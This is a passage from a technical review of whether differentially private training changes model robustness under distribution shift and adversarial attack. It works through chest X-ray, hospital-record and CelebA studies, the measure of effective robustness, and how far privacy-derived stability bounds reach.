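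The trend reversed when C was very large. From about C = 3, the private model's accuracy leveled off as the attack grew stronger, and it leveled off at a higher accuracy when C was larger. Tursynbek and colleagues took this to mean that privacy and robustness do not conflict in this setting, and suggested that the larger noise had helped training escape poor solutions.

The apparent robustness at large C was probably a failure of the attack. FGSM and PGD both rely on the model's gradients. If most of these are zero and the rest are extremely large, the attacks fail even though nearby adversarial examples exist. This is called gradient masking. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) found that PGD stalled on one of their two MNIST networks when σ was 2 or 3 and C was 10. The boundary attack, which needs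 only the model's predicted labels, fooled the standard model on 19.1% of images and the two private models on 98.3% and 93.6%, with changes of the same maximum size.

Their results at C = 1, the clipping norm in the main MNIST-C experiment, are less one-sided. At σ = 1.3, the boundary attack fooled the private version of each network more often than the standard version when it could make only small changes, but less often when it could make changes twice as large.

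Fragility also depends on tuning. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) argue that earlier researchers found private models fragile because they chose poor training settings. Bu and Zhang took a network that had learned general visual features from unlabelled ImageNet photographs and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. The clipping norm and learning rate do not affect the privacy budget, ε, so they could tune these settings for either clean accuracy or robustness. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD attacks. The attack size is the most that any pixel value can change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

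| Attack size | Private (ε = 2), tuned for accuracy | Private (ε = 2), tuned for robustness | Standard, tuned for accuracy | Standard, tuned for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.87 | 89.69 | 94.55 | 94.29 |
| 2 | 33.21 | 81.05 | 59.56 | 79.79 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 68.85 | 15.99 | 53.56 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 39.63 | 0.00 | 8.14 |

All four models in the table started from the same pre-trained network. At attack size 4, tuning alone raises the private model's accuracy from almost zero to 68.85%, 15 points above the best standard model. A researcher who tuned both models for clean accuracy would have concluded that privacy destroys robustness.

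The advantage has limits. When Bu and Zhang trained on adversarial examples, the usual defence, the standard model was more accurate than the private one at attack size 4 (83.1% against 75.6%). When they trained every layer of a network on CelebA without tuning carefully for robustness, an attack of size 2 reduced the accuracy of both the standard model and the private model at ε = 2 to about 1%. Their results refute the claim that private training always makes models more vulnerable, but the clearest gains come from training a single layer on top of public features.

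The same objection could apply to the MNIST-C results. Tursynbek and colleagues used the same learning rate for private and non-private training, and a better-tuned private model might have performed better on the fog and brightness corruptions.

### How noise could damage learned features

Xu explains mathematically why private training might cause fragility, using a network and a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input has two patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains random noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, much as most people write a seven without a bar but some add one. The network has $m$ filters for each class. It compares every filter with both patches, sets negative responses to zero, and averages the responses over the filters for each class.

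Consider one group, meaning the examples of one class that share a feature $u$. The bound on the group's test loss has three parts: an error that vanishes as training proceeds, an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, and an error due to privacy. The privacy error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{m\,\sigma_n}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,\lVert u\rVert}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{C}{\lVert u\rVert + \sigma_p\sqrt{d}}.$$

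Here $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each update, $\sigma_p$ is the noise level in the useless patch, $\gamma$ is the group's share of the training data, and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the strength of the group's feature. The feature-to-noise ratio is $\lVert u\rVert/\sigma_n$.

The formula gives three reasons why accuracy could differ between groups. A group may have a weak feature, which the privacy noise obscures. It may have long gradients, which clipping shortens more. Or it may be rare, so that few examples push the network towards its feature. If two groups have equally strong features but make up 95% and 5% of the data, the privacy term for the smaller group is 19 times as large. A subpopulation shift towards the rare group could raise the network's average loss sharply, which is consistent with the CelebA results for private training without reweighting.

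The bound has unspecified constants, so it can't predict how large the harm will be. Xu also proves a lower bound on the expected loss that rises as the feature-to-noise ratio falls, so the harm is not just an artefact of a loose upper bound. In an experiment on MNIST at ε = 3, cutting the training examples of the digit 5 from 3,000 to 100, while keeping 3,000 of every other digit, reduced accuracy on fives from 97% to 71%. That agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't include a standard model, which would probably also get worse at recognising a digit it had rarely seen.

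According to the analysis, noise could also corrupt what the filters learn. Every private update adds a random vector to each filter, and in a high-dimensional space, nearly all of that vector points in directions unrelated to any class. These vectors partly cancel, but their sum still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates. The filters therefore respond to meaningless patterns. Those responses may do little harm on familiar data, but an attacker can exploit them by adding those patterns to the input.

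Xu derives an upper bound on the loss under attack that includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{Td}\,\sigma_n$, which grows with the noise $\sigma_n$. However, an upper bound that rises with noise does not prove that the loss itself rises, and the bound has a second term, proportional to $TC$, that does not depend on noise. The theorem covers small changes that an attacker chooses, so it does not directly predict the effect of fog or changes in brightness. Xu also cites an analysis by Shi and colleagues (2026) which suggests that privacy noise can improve generalisation in two-layer networks when the data have very many dimensions.

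### Fine-tuning on different features

Xu also argues that public pre-training helps less when the private data have different features. In the simplified model, each class has one feature, $u_1$ or $u_2$, of equal strength. The network first learns these without privacy. It then trains privately on data whose features have rotated by an angle θ:

$$u_1' = \cos\theta\,u_1 + \sin\theta\,u_2, \qquad u_2' = \cos\theta\,u_2 - \sin\theta\,u_1.$$

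At θ = 0, nothing has changed. At θ = 90 degrees, the feature of class 1 is the one that indicated class 2 during pre-training, so what the network has learned is misleading. The bound on the loss after fine-tuning depends on the starting loss, which rises with θ. If the starting loss is higher than that of a randomly initialised network, pre-training can do more harm than good. More fine-tuning steps reduce the effect of a high starting loss, but under a fixed privacy budget they also require more noise in each step.

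To test this on real images, Xu pre-trained networks on upright images, fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones, and measured their accuracy on other images with the same rotation.

| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network, a ResNet-18, is 21 points better than the small one when the images are upright but 12 points worse when they are rotated 67.5 degrees. The network that benefits most from public data can therefore lose its advantage when the private data look different from the public data, as chest X-rays do.

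The rotation experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from privacy, because it has no standard fine-tuning for comparison, and unfamiliar features would make standard fine-tuning harder too. The shift is also between the pre-training data and the private data, while the fine-tuning and test images have the same rotation. The results therefore describe how well private training adapts to new data. They don't show how well a model would work on a new hospital's scans without being fine-tuned on them.

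## The case that the smaller gap is not robustness

A private model's accuracy can fall less under shift just because it started lower. If private training lowers accuracy on familiar data and leaves accuracy on shifted data about the same, the gap shrinks without any improvement on shifted data. That could explain Hulkund's smaller gap under covariate shift, but not the MNIST-C result, where private training widened the gap.

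Medical imaging studies have repeatedly found that private training lowers performance on familiar data. In *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, a classifier of children's chest X-rays had an AUC of 96.0 without privacy, 88.2 at ε = 2.69 and 84.8 at ε = 0.52. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* also found lower accuracy with private training, on 193,311 chest X-rays and 1,625 CT scans. These results don't establish whether the loss carries over to other hospitals.

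### Chest X-rays from five institutions

Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models*, compared private and standard training on 591,682 chest X-rays from five datasets, collected in Vietnam, the United States, Germany and Spain. They trained one standard model and one private model on each dataset, with ε between 0.72 and 1.17 for the private models, and tested both on held-out images from all five. The models predicted whether each patient had an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs, pneumonia or collapsed lung tissue, and whether the patient was healthy.

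The shifts between these datasets are large and of several kinds. Cardiomegaly appears in 46.7% of images in UKA-CXR, the German dataset, but in only 2.5% of those in ChestX-ray14, one of the American ones. The X-rays always pass through the patient from front to back in UKA-CXR and from back to front in VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese dataset. Radiologists labelled those two datasets by hand, while software extracted the labels for the American ones.

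The table gives the average AUC across the five labels, in percent. The figures for models trained elsewhere are averages over the other four datasets.

| Tested on | Standard, trained there | Standard, trained elsewhere | Private, trained elsewhere | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 94 | 87 | 87 | 0.96 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 78 | 73 | 71 | 0.12 |
| CheXpert | 82 | 75 | 74 | 0.18 |
| UKA-CXR | 88 | 70 | 70 | 0.90 |
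| PadChest | 89 | 82 | 82 | 0.35 |

The private models did almost as well as the standard ones on datasets they weren't trained on, with an average AUC of 76.8 compared with 77.3 over all 20 pairings of a training set with a different test set. Rounded to the nearest point, the private model was worse in 11 pairings, better in six and equal in three. Loosening the privacy budget to between 4 and 9 made no clear difference to the external results, and two other network architectures gave similar patterns.

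Cardiomegaly was the exception, with an average external AUC of 83 for the standard models and 81 for the private ones (P = 0.01). Private training reduced the AUC most for the models trained on UKA-CXR, from 87 to 83.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also report how much performance drops at a new institution, and they find nearly the same drop with and without private training. But they measure both drops from the AUC of the standard model trained at the test institution. On CheXpert, for example, they subtract the AUC of every model trained elsewhere from 82. Because the baseline is the same, comparing the drops adds nothing to comparing the external AUCs, and it leaves out how well the private models did on data from their own institutions. A shift gap, as the term is used here, compares one model's performance on two distributions, so these drops aren't shift gaps.

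The study's supplement lists every model's sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition that the model flags) and specificity (the share of patients without it that the model clears), which is enough to calculate the real shift gaps. The average of the two is called balanced accuracy. It is 50% for random guessing and does not depend directly on how common a condition is, which helps when the datasets differ so much. The figures below are percentages, accurate to about half a point because the published values are rounded.

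| Trained on | Own data, standard | Own data, private | Elsewhere, standard | Elsewhere, private | Shift gap, standard | Shift gap, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 87.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 19.3 | 14.1 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 71.0 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 73.0 | −2.6 | −4.5 |
| CheXpert | 75.0 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| UKA-CXR | 80.0 | 76.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| PadChest | 82.5 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 9.9 | 6.3 |
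| Average | 79.2 | 75.7 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 4.3 |

Private training lowered a model's performance by 3.5 points at its own institution and by about half a point at other institutions. The average shift gap therefore fell from 7.3 points to 4.3 without any improvement at the other institutions. A paper that reported only the gap could have presented this as a 40% gain in robustness.

The gaps for ChestX-ray14 are negative because some test sets are harder than others, perhaps due to more mistakes in software labels. Models trained on ChestX-ray14 did better on almost every other dataset than on their own. These differences in difficulty distort the gap for any one training set, but they cancel in the average, where each dataset has the same weight as an in-distribution test set and as an out-of-distribution one.

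The standard models were also trained on randomly rotated and flipped copies of the images. The private models were not, because earlier work had found that such copies hurt private training. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model, on either the original distribution or shifted data, could come from those extra images.

### Failing to find a difference

None of the five P values in the AUC table is below 0.05, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that private training has almost no effect on performance in external domains. High P values don't establish that, because results like these would be unsurprising if the true difference were zero but might be equally unsurprising if it were two points.

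The tests' statistical power depends on what counts as one observation. The study doesn't specify this, but the P values roughly match paired tests in which each observation is one training dataset. If so, each test had only four pairs, even though the test sets contain thousands of images.

On ChestX-ray14, the private models scored 0, 1, 2 and 2 points below their standard counterparts, an average loss of 1.25 points. With only four pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.8 points to a gain of about 0.3. On UKA-CXR, the average difference is zero, but the interval extends about 3 points in each direction because one private model did 3 points worse and the other three each did 1 point better.

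Showing that two methods perform equally well requires choosing the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checking that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of one point of AUC, none of the five comparisons would pass. The researchers also adjusted their P values for the number of comparisons, which usually raises them. This reduces the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, but the risk here is missing one that does.

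The supplement does report some differences, including a drop in the visiting models' average specificity on CheXpert from 67% with standard training to 64% with private training (P = 0.01). A drop like this may not show up in AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients and not on the cutoff between positive and negative.

Individual pairs of models also differ by more than sampling error in the test images would explain. On UKA-CXR, the private model trained on CheXpert has an AUC of 68 (95% interval 68 to 69), and its standard counterpart has 71 (70 to 71). But these intervals don't include variation between training runs. Retraining the private model with new random noise might give a different score, and each pairing in the main comparison seems to rest on one training run.

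The study is good evidence that private training at ε ≈ 1 neither ruined external performance nor noticeably improved it. A loss of a point or two at a particular institution is still quite possible.

### Hospital records from year to year

In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) tested models on a shift over time, using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with 21,877 patient stays between 2001 and 2012. The patients and the hospital's practices changed a little every year. Between 2008 and 2009 the hospital also switched record-keeping software, which changed the data much more. The researchers trained models on one period, tested them on the same period and on a later year, and used the difference, called the shift gap, to measure robustness.

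The models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care, whether the stay would exceed three days, and when staff would give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each task had a logistic regression and a neural network. The first two tasks used a GRU-D, a network that reads irregular sequences of measurements, and the third used a convolutional network (CNN).

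In the table below, AUC is the average over the shifted test years, in percent, so it measures performance under shift, not the gap. The correlations are between the size of the shift gap and the severity of the shift, so a positive value means the gap tended to be larger when the shift was more severe.

| Task | Model | Private ε | AUC, standard | AUC, private | Correlation, standard | Correlation, private |
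|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Logistic regression | 3.54 | 82 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Death | GRU-D | 2.65 | 79 | 53 | 0.23 | −0.24 |
| Long stay | Logistic regression | 3.54 | 69 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Long stay | GRU-D | 2.65 | 67 | 61 | −0.57 | 0.17 |
| Vasopressor | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 90 | 77 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Vasopressor | CNN | 0.66 | 88 | 68 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Private training lowered AUC on the shifted data in every row, by 6 to 26 points, and left one model barely better than chance. This goes against the idea that private training leaves shifted performance unchanged. In the radiograph study, by contrast, the loss from private training nearly disappeared at other hospitals.

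To measure how severe a shift was, Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained a classifier to tell patients in the training period from patients in the test year. They picked the 100 test patients that this classifier most confidently assigned to the test year, and checked how accurate a standard prediction model was on them. Low accuracy meant a severe shift. A logistic regression model predicting death was 93% accurate on these patients in 2007 and 14% accurate in 2009, after the software changed.

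The correlations show no consistent benefit from privacy. From standard to private training, the correlation fell in four rows and rose in two. With only 11 test years, a correlation has to be at least about 0.6 to reach P < 0.05, so most of these could easily be chance. The researchers call all of them non-significant, but by their own P values the CNN's gap grew significantly with the severity of the shift, both without privacy and with it (P = 0.03 for the private model).

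Correlation is also a poor measure of robustness because it reflects how consistently the gap follows the severity of the shift, not how big the gap is. A model whose gap rises steadily from one point to two can have a correlation of 1, while a model that guesses at random has almost no gap in any year and so a correlation near zero.

In one result that looked like robustness, the private models that predicted death were more stable than the standard ones when the software changed. But their average AUCs were 60 and 53, so their performance had little room to fall. Suriyakumar and colleagues add in a footnote that the stability did not appear with objective perturbation, a private method that adds noise to the loss function instead of the gradients. On the other tasks, performance fell in 2009, and the private CNN dropped much more than the standard one. The researchers judged the loss of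 accuracy too extreme for a firm conclusion about robustness.

Privacy noise may not be the main reason for the loss in performance. The GRU-D's AUC for predicting death fell from 79 to 59 even under a very weak privacy setting (σ = 0.1, C = 5), where ε was above 150,000 and the training gave no privacy in practice. Clipping or poor training settings could have caused most of the drop.

### Effective robustness

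Effective robustness is meant to separate methods that help with distribution shift from those that only change ordinary accuracy. The idea grew out of work on ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) introduced a new ImageNet test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Existing models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, but the drops were predictable, since models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one.

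Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this regularity into a measure. Take many standard models, plot their shifted accuracy against their accuracy on familiar data, and fit a curve $\beta$ through the points. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above the curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big).$$

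They fitted the curve after converting each accuracy $a$ to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%.

A model can gain effective robustness by losing accuracy on familiar data while its accuracy on shifted data stays the same. Taori and colleagues therefore paired effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when a method is applied to a given model. A useful method should improve both. In the radiograph study, the relative robustness of private training is about zero or slightly negative, whether measured by AUC or balanced accuracy.

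Its effective robustness is harder to judge. Recht and colleagues found that each point gained on the old ImageNet test set brought more than one point on the new one. On that pattern, a less accurate model should have a larger gap, which counts against the argument that private models have a smaller gap simply because they have less accuracy to lose. If the chest X-ray models followed the same pattern, private models that lost 3.5 points in distribution would have lost more than 3.5 points under shift, but they lost half a point. Measured against an ImageNet-like curve, they would have clear effective robustness.

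But chest X-rays may not follow that pattern. Part of a model's advantage at its own hospital could come from learning local practices that don't carry over to other hospitals, such as how staff position patients or how the labelling software reads reports. A model that learned less about these practices, whether because of private training or early stopping, would lose accuracy only at its own hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found a strong link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data for many datasets, but a weaker one for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. So the curve has to come from standard models trained on the same X-rays.

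### A fair comparison

Suppose a standard model is 90% accurate on familiar data and 75% accurate on shifted data, while a private model scores 80% and 69%. The gap is 15 points for the standard model and 11 for the private one, but we can't tell from these numbers alone whether privacy improved robustness.

We can save copies of the standard model throughout its training and pick the one that is 80% accurate on familiar data. The table shows two possible outcomes.

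| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fully trained | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Private | 80 | 69 | 11 |
| Standard, stopped early: outcome 1 | 80 | 69 | 11 |
| Standard, stopped early: outcome 2 | 80 | 63 | 17 |

If the early copy also scores 69% on shifted data, the private model has no effective robustness. It behaves like any model that has only partly learned the task, and stopping early would give the same small gap. If the early copy scores 63%, private training has added 6 points of effective robustness that stopping early doesn't provide.

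Even then, a hospital that didn't need privacy should choose the fully trained standard model. The effective robustness would matter to researchers who want to know why private training helps, and perhaps to a hospital that needs privacy and wants to know what it is giving up.

This comparison takes little extra work, because every standard training run passes through the lower accuracies. The researchers only have to save copies of the model during training and test them on both datasets. They could also build the same curve with smaller networks. Doing both would be better, since a fully trained small network may fail differently from a large one stopped early in training. If the private model lies above both curves, underfitting becomes a much less likely explanation.

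Two models with similar average accuracy can perform very differently on particular groups. In the CelebA experiment of Kulynych and colleagues, the private model nearly matched the standard one overall but was much worse on blond men. A matched comparison for a subpopulation shift should therefore include accuracy for each group.

Both kinds of model also need equally careful tuning. Researchers should give each method the same number of trial runs, search learning rates and training lengths that suit it, and choose the best settings on held-out data from the training distribution. Reusing the settings from standard training for private training would be unfair, because clipping changes which learning rates work. If researchers choose the private settings by accuracy on shifted data, they should do the same for standard training. In Bu and Zhang's results on adversarial examples, tuning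 alone reversed the ranking of private and standard models.

Tuning also weakens privacy, because every trial run on sensitive data reveals a little more about that data. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that their reported ε values don't include the privacy lost during their searches. This doesn't affect the finished model's robustness, but a private model that needed 200 trials would have a weaker privacy guarantee than its reported ε implies.

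None of the radiograph or hospital-records results includes a standard model matched to the private one. The radiograph study comes closest to showing what this position predicts, because private training clearly lowers performance on data from the training source but hardly lowers it on data from elsewhere. Its results don't distinguish a harmless loss of knowledge about the training source from a specific benefit of private training.

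### Pre-training as a confound

Every model in the main radiograph comparison started from a network pre-trained on 210,652 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. This shared start could explain why the private and standard models differed so little, though it can't explain any difference between them. If the models learned most of their general X-ray features from MIMIC-CXR, both would do about equally well at a new hospital, however they were trained afterwards.

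Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues noticed that private training held up as well on VinDr-CXR, with 15,000 training images, as on datasets five to ten times larger. They attribute this to private training's tendency to prevent overfitting, but the shared pre-training would explain it just as well. Fitting only a new final layer to the labels, with the rest of the pre-trained network unchanged, could test this. If that network already reached an AUC of 75 at other hospitals, the private and standard models would have had little room to differ.

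A second experiment on the images of ChestX-ray14 shows how much the starting point can matter. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, and private training at ε = 0.84 cut its average AUC from 84 to 49, which is no better than chance. In the radiograph study, private training on the same collection at ε = 1.01 lowered balanced accuracy by only 2.5 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the radiograph study's network was pre-trained on X-rays instead of everyday photographs. But the networks and labels also differed, and Suriyakumar and colleagues took their training settings from earlier non-private work. Their network was also near chance at ε = 174,000, which suggests that the settings contributed more to its poor performance than the privacy noise did.

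Pre-training can also improve robustness by itself. Taori and colleagues found that most methods gave no effective robustness under natural distribution shifts, and that the main exception was training on larger and more diverse data.

Ideally, researchers would therefore train private and standard models, each with and without public pre-training, to see whether private training changes robustness in the same way in both cases. In medical imaging, the private model without pre-training may be too weak to be informative. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that private medical models need suitable pre-training to learn properly.

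The shift between public and private data is easily confused with the shift at issue here. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning under Distribution Shift* (Thaker et al., 2024) studied three tasks in which the public and private data were very different. A publicly trained model did badly on the private task without further training, and so did a model trained privately from scratch. Starting private training from the public model's features still raised accuracy by up to 67% over starting from scratch.

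Their explanation is that public and private data can share a small set of useful features even when their tasks differ. The length of DP-SGD's noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters it trains. If public data have already narrowed the problem from a million directions to a hundred, the noise vector is about 100 times shorter, and the private data only have to determine how to combine the shared features. This explanation is harder to reconcile with Xu's rotation experiments, where a pre-trained network lost its advantage as the private images were turned further from the public ones. The features may have been less useful after rotation.

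Like the rotation experiments, these results don't show how a private model performs when the data changes after training. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans and then sends it to another hospital faces a second shift, and public features could help both private and standard models there too.

### Language models

Few studies, even from 2025 and 2026, seem to compare language models after private and standard fine-tuning on unfamiliar domains while matching their performance on the training domain. The closest is the DistilGPT-2 experiment in *LLM-CEG*, which fine-tuned on medical sentences and tested on general text. Testing for effective robustness would require stopping the standard fine-tuning when the model's perplexity on new medical sentences matched that of a private model, and then comparing the two on general text.

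General text is also too easy a test, because almost any test domain will overlap with the public text used in pre-training, and private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning examples. A better test would fine-tune on one hospital's notes and test on another's. It would also include the pre-trained model without fine-tuning, to show how much private and non-private fine-tuning each added.

VaultGemma avoids this problem because its pre-training was private, but it is hard to match to a standard model. GPT-2, for instance, is weaker than VaultGemma at factual recall and stronger at choosing the likely continuation of a passage. Google could solve this by training a non-private model on the same data and saving copies during training. Researchers could then choose the copy that predicts new text from the training mixture as well as VaultGemma does, and compare the two on text from sources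 that the mixture left out.

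## What a privacy guarantee implies about shifted data

A privacy guarantee limits a model's train-test gap, but it places no limit on the shift gap, however small ε is.

No formula in ε and δ alone can rule out a large accuracy drop under distribution shift, because even a perfectly private rule can have one. Suppose a hospital labels every X-ray healthy. This rule ignores the training data, so it is private with ε = 0 and δ = 0. If 5% of the hospital's patients are ill, the rule is about 95% accurate on both training data and fresh data, and its average train-test gap is zero. At another hospital where half the patients are ill, its accuracy is 50%, a shift gap of 45 points.

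To see what privacy does limit, let $\varphi(z;\theta)$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z$, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Let $S$ be the training set, $D$ the training distribution and $D'$ the shifted one. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D'}\varphi - \mathbb{E}_{S}\varphi}_{\text{total gap}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\varphi - \mathbb{E}_{S}\varphi}_{\text{train-test gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D'}\varphi - \mathbb{E}_{D}\varphi}_{\text{shift gap}}.$$

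Kulynych and colleagues bound the train-test gap in two steps: privacy implies stability, and stability implies distributional generalisation.

### From privacy to stability

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A training procedure is η-stable in total variation if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of models by at most η. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) treats differential privacy as a form of stability, and notes that stability is desirable even when the data isn't about people.

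Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities that training on two neighbouring datasets produces a model in some set $K$. Privacy requires $p \le e^{\varepsilon}p' + \delta$. Since $p'$ is at most 1, the difference $p - p'$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses this bound to derive stability from privacy, but warns that the required level of privacy may be impractical. Once ε passes 0.69, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

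Kulynych and colleagues get a better bound by using the guarantee twice. It also applies to the models outside $K$, with the datasets swapped, so $1 - p' \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p) + \delta$. Adding the two inequalities and solving for the difference gives

$$p - p' \le \eta, \qquad \eta = \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

They also construct a procedure that reaches this value exactly, so ε and δ alone can't give a smaller bound on stability.

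### From stability to the train-test gap

Suppose we draw $n-1$ examples from $D$, then two more, $z$ and $z'$, and train a model on the $n-1$ examples plus $z$. The model's score on $z$ is a training score, and its score on $z'$ is a test score.

If we replace $z$ with $z'$ in the training set and train again, the average score on $z$ changes by at most η, because only one training example has changed. But $z$ is now a fresh example. Because $z$ and $z'$ come from the same distribution, the average fresh score is the same whichever of them is in the training set. The average training score and the average fresh score therefore differ by at most η.

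This last step fails under distribution shift. If $z'$ came from a different hospital, the swap would put that hospital's scan into the training set and test the model on a scan from the original hospital, so the result would not be the quantity we want.

The table gives bounds on the train-test gap for δ near zero. A bound of 0.46 allows a gap of 46 percentage points.

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ | Mutual-information bound | η, replacing one example | η, if ε covers adding or removing one |
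|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 1 | none | none | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 3 | none | none | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 8 | none | none | 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The mutual-information column comes from *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020), which measures how much a model reveals about which examples it was trained on. For δ = 0, the paper's result limits the gap to ε.

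The last column matters because the theorem is about replacing an example, while the definition used by Abadi and colleagues is about adding or removing one. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, which doubles ε and, when ε is small, slightly more than doubles δ.

### What common budgets guarantee

At ε = 8, the theorem allows a model to be 99.9% accurate on its training data and wrong on all other data. At ε = 3, it still allows a 91-point gap between training and test accuracy. In practice, private models usually have much smaller gaps, such as 12 points for blond men in CelebA. The theorem can't explain such small gaps at the privacy budgets people normally use, so something else about the training must be responsible.

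Stability can also come from sources other than privacy. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) shows that combining many models can produce much more stability than the procedure's total-variation privacy would imply.

Part of the problem is that a single (ε, δ) pair is a poor summary of DP-SGD's privacy. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, examine a run of 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4, in which each step uses about a third of the data. Suppose an attacker tries to identify training examples and wrongly flags 10% of the examples that weren't in the training set. The (ε, δ) pair implies only that he can correctly flag at most 99.95% of the training examples, while a full analysis of the run lowers that limit to 61%.

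Total-variation distance is the most an attacker's true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate. For this run, it is at least 0.51 in the worst case the analysis allows. Gomez and colleagues found that a Gaussian curve fits the run almost perfectly, and the curve through the point with that 0.51 gap gives a distance of about 0.56, compared with about 0.999 from the (ε, δ) pair. This limit is much tighter, but capping the train-test gap at 56 percentage points still explains very little.

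It's also possible to skip ε altogether. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, study a version of DP-SGD that uses every example once per pass, at a random step. With $M$ steps per pass and $E$ passes, they show that the total-variation distance is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}{M}\right)^{E} - 1}.$$

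Their result compares a real example with a blank one, so the bound doubles when one real example replaces another. For 1,000 steps per pass, 10 passes and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.066, which limits the train-test gap to about 13 points. Raising σ to about 2.1 lowers the limit to 5 points. But with 20 steps per pass, 50 passes and σ = 1, the formula gives no useful limit. Training on a large dataset with small batches can therefore have a meaningful guarantee that isn't apparent from its ε, but that guarantee can disappear with many passes in large batches.

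An engineer who wants stability and doesn't care about privacy could choose the noise to meet a total-variation target directly. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) finds that this needs up to 3.5 times less noise than first converting the target to a value of ε. Choosing the noise this way gives weaker protection against attackers who flag few examples but are usually right about them.

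All these limits apply to averages over many datasets and training runs. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial procedure in which half the models get every training example right and the other half get every one wrong. Every model is about as accurate as a coin flip on fresh data, so the average train-test gap is zero. Someone who trained one model and saw perfect training accuracy would learn nothing about its accuracy on fresh data.

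They fix this by bounding the average absolute gap at 4η for training sets of at least $2/\eta^2$ examples. This stronger bound requires a small ε and a large training set. Using it to be 90% sure that one model's gap is within 10 points requires an η of 0.0025, which means ε ≈ 0.005 and at least 320,000 examples.

### Shifts that the theorem can reach

The theorem covers any score between 0 and 1, and Kulynych and colleagues include a model's loss on a corrupted copy of an example. An engineer who can simulate fog can therefore add it to the training images after training and measure the model's accuracy on them. If η is small, that accuracy predicts the model's accuracy on fresh foggy images. This lets the engineer detect a private model's failure in fog using only its training images, but it doesn't make the model more accurate in fog.

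It can also reach some shifts in which the examples themselves come from a different distribution. The following is a short derivation from the theorem. Suppose we know the density ratio $w(z)$, which is how much more common each example is in $D'$ than in $D$, and that it never exceeds $B$. Averaging over shifted data is the same as taking a weighted average over the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}\varphi = \mathbb{E}_{D}[w\varphi].$$

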